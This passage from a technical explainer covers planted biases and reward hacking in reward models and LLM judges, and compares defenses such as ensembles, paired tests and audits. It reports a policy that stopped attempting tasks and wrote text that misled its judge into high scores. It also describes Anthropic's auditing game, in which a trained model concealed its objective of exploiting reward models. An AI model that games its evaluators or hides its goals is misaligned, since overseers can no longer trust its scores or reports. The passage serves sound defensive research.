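The team then read the answers and found the same strategy in over 100 examples from a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. The policy had stopped attempting what the user asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge into giving a high score, though nobody had taught it to do this. The team changed the reference judge's instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this behavior, but the judge still failed to detect it.

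The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2, the public benchmark that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Policies based on two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark. A later version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks and scored over 86% on both parts.

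The shared teacher probably explains much of the reference judge's failure. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the reference judge's scores without showing them its reasoning, the resulting policies no longer did well with the reference judge, so the divergence that serves as a warning returned. A judge that imitates the reference judge closely enough seems to inherit its weak points, so the same responses fool both. GPT-4.1 had not taught any of the judges, though, so at least some of the weakness must be more common.

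A planted preference for a brand name would probably not carry over to an unrelated judge, because nothing would make that judge favor the name. However, long training against a shared reward model can exploit general weaknesses of automatic judges as well as the planted bias.

### Ensembles

Another approach is to combine several reward models during training, so that the policy can't exploit the faults of any one of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining five reward models. The first takes the average score, the second takes the lowest, and the third subtracts from the average a penalty that grows with the variance among the models' scores.

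A random 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators. Under best-of-N selection, averaging the reward models' scores still allowed overoptimization, but the two more cautious methods prevented it. Under PPO, these methods also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

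All five members had learned from identical data and differed only in their random seeds. This was enough because random label errors do not favor any particular feature. Planted errors do, and every member sees them. The small model shows the difference. Suppose five reward models agree exactly on quality, some of them have the bonus of 1, and reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 reaches its optimum:

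| How the ensemble combines scores | One member poisoned | Three poisoned | All five poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.3% | 14.9% | 28.0% |
| Average minus half the variance | 6.3% | 12.1% | 28.0% |
| Lowest score | 5.0% | 5.0% | 28.0% |

The percentages are the share of answers with the feature after training; the share before training was 5%. Taking the lowest score gives complete protection as long as one member is clean. If all five were trained on the same poisoned pairs, the ensemble behaves exactly like a single poisoned reward model, and may be more misleading because all five scores agree.

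Eisenstein and colleagues observed this even though no one had attacked their reward models. Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. But some faults persisted in every ensemble because all the members shared them. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats, and models trained to write factual summaries made them too short. The members had different base models but were trained on the same preference data, and a planted bias would persist for the same reason.

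They also point out that, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, one reward model's scores may all be several points lower than another's. The lowest score would then nearly always come from the same model. To prevent this, they added a term to the loss that keeps each pair's scores centered near zero.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested ensembles of two LLM judges on the medical questions. The best single judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced a policy that scored 0.339 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1.

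| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged | 0.307 |
| The same pair, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same pair, weighted and disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Plain averaging scored between its two judges, at 0.296 and 0.338. Confidence weighting, which gives a judge less influence when it spreads its probability over several ratings, did not beat the best single judge either. The improvement came from replacing an answer's reward with the group's average when the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, so that GRPO neither encourages nor discourages that answer.

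The size of the gain is uncertain. On a smaller set of prompts, lowering the cut-off for the first pair from 30% to 25% reduced the score from 0.330 to 0.301, and raising it to 35% reduced it to 0.273. Sharp drops on both sides suggest that chance played a role. On science questions, the gain over single judges was not statistically significant. But the best ensemble also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the answers.

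Dropping disputed answers is a promising defense if only one of the two judges has a planted bias, because the bias itself causes the disputes. In four later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the method dropped about a quarter of all answers. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of them, so the method was mostly removing answers that one judge scored generously. It would miss a bias that raises scores only slightly, because the 30% threshold for a dispute equals 1.2 points on the five-point scale, and it does not correct biases that both judges share. Liu, Harrington and colleagues add that it could also discard cases in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem and the other misses it.

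### Why benchmarks miss a narrow bias

Reward models are usually tested on a benchmark of preference pairs with known answers and scored by the percentage they rank correctly. Every pair counts equally, so a bias that affects few pairs barely changes the score. If one benchmark answer in 1,000 has the planted feature, the bonus in the small model reverses about one pair in 2,000. On a benchmark of 3,000 pairs, that adds one or two mistakes, while the standard error for a reward model with 75% accuracy is about 24 mistakes.

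Selection and training then make the feature more common, so these mistakes become much more frequent in use than they were in the benchmark.

Reward models with nearly identical accuracy can also behave very differently in use. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models of the same size differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on a summarization benchmark. Yet when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges whose agreement with the reference judge was 85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement. Only the first, which had learned the reference judge's reasoning, produced policies that the reference judge scored highly.

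### Checks that need no second judge

A more sensitive test compares the reward model's scores for two versions of the same answer, one with a feature and one without. In the small model, quality cancels out and the difference is b. If adding the feature makes the answer worse by c, the difference is b − c, which also determines whether the feature spreads during training.

The test needs few examples. If editing the answers adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1, 100 pairs can measure a bonus of 1 at ten standard errors. A bonus of 0.05, which could dominate a policy's behavior at Meta's β of 0.01, takes about 1,600 pairs to measure at two standard errors. Scoring the same pairs with a second judge gives an estimate of s, once the developer puts both judges' scores on the same scale.

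The result needs a baseline, because a reward model can seem neutral when it is not, as in the *RankPoison* attack. The baseline can be an earlier reward model or one trained on other data.

The main limitation is that the developer has to guess which feature to test. A program can try thousands of company names, but at the usual 5% significance level, testing 10,000 harmless names would produce about 500 false alarms, so flagged names need a second test on new answers. The search can succeed without the exact name, because a planted preference may extend to similar names, as it did from Coca Cola to Pepsi. The test would also usually miss a bias that appears only when a trigger is present.

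Counting how often features appear in the policy's answers before and after training can suggest which ones to test. With 1,000 answers from each version, a rise from 5% to 28% is too large to be sampling noise. Wang and colleagues' log-reading agent automates much of this work. A paired test can then show whether the reward model favors the feature or good answers contain it more often. Neither check would find an invisible preference like the one Kim and Choi transferred.

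Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that uses only the policy's own probabilities. The developer shows the policy the rubric, samples answers, and measures how much less likely those answers are without the rubric in the prompt. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. It can show when useful learning has stopped. But it requires a written rubric, which a trained reward model doesn't have, and it would not identify a planted feature.

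A developer can also look for the bias in the preference data. When only one answer in a pair has a given feature, that answer should win about as often in every dataset and for every annotator. If one source differs sharply, the developer can train a reward model without it and repeat the paired test. This requires a record of where each comparison came from. Casper and colleagues describe an annotator who prefers harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, a pattern that is much easier to find by checking each annotator separately than by checking the pooled data. Removing pairs that the reward model fits poorly is a weaker substitute, as the attempted defense against *RankPoison* showed.

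Finally, people can read the answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered by reading that their best policy had stopped doing its task, and OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins the same way. If a feature appears in 5% of a policy's answers, a sample of sixty has a 95% chance of including at least one example, though a reader may not notice a single mention. Reading many answers from the same policy in a row makes repetition easier to spot.

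### Anthropic's auditing game

An experimenter who plants a bias knows what it is, so it is hard to test how well these methods work when nobody knows what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, solved this by having other people do the search. They trained a language model on invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents. It had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, which it tended to conceal when asked about it.

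Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tested the model's behavior, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and read its replies, and it failed to find the objective.

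Four teams are too few to say which method works best, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal. Outside evaluators and customers usually have the same limited access as the fourth team. The game's training data also included documents that openly described the biases, whereas a poisoned preference dataset contains only ordinary-looking comparisons. Finding the source of a bias planted in a reward model could therefore be much harder than the game, even with full access.

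### Which job to separate first

Of the reward model's three jobs, evaluation takes the least compute to give to a separate judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps on batches of 1,024, so the training judge scored at least 1.2 million answers in the longest runs. Running a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy. Their test set had 1,000 prompts, so scoring one checkpoint with another judge took less than 0.1% as many judgments.

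These checks can cost very little. Liu, Harrington and colleagues paid $18.42 for GPT-4o to score 6,400 answers during training, or about $3 per 1,000. Their two-judge ensemble cost $4.46 for the same number, but doubled the wait for scores. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 judging a full training run. Paired tests cost even less with a trained reward model, which can score a few thousand short answers quickly. Human reading costs more per answer, but reading a few hundred answers from each major version is modest work. The expensive options are an ensemble whose members have different pretraining and a strong judge that supplies the reward at every step.

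Evaluation also comes first because a separate judge can reveal problems in the other two jobs. Without one, the developer can't tell whether replacing the filter or the reward made any difference. The developer should use the new judge to choose checkpoints and settings as well as to score the final policy. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest tracking the share of rubric criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects during training. If the reference judge is used to choose among many checkpoints, the choice will also favor checkpoints it overrates, so the final comparison needs new prompts and preferably human readers.

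A separate evaluation detects the bias but does not stop it from spreading. Replacing the training reward limits the spread more than replacing the filter does. In the small model, a clean filter with a poisoned reward still leaves the feature in 28% of answers. A poisoned filter with a clean reward leaves it in 7% or 20%, depending on how the policy learns from the filtered answers. Sanderson and colleagues also found that clean preference training largely undid poisoned fine-tuning.

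The filter should be replaced before the reward if the policy almost never shows the feature at first, or if the filtered answers come from a different model. In both cases, the filter can introduce a feature that reinforcement learning might not discover by itself. Replacing the filter also requires less scoring than replacing the reward, because each candidate is scored only once.
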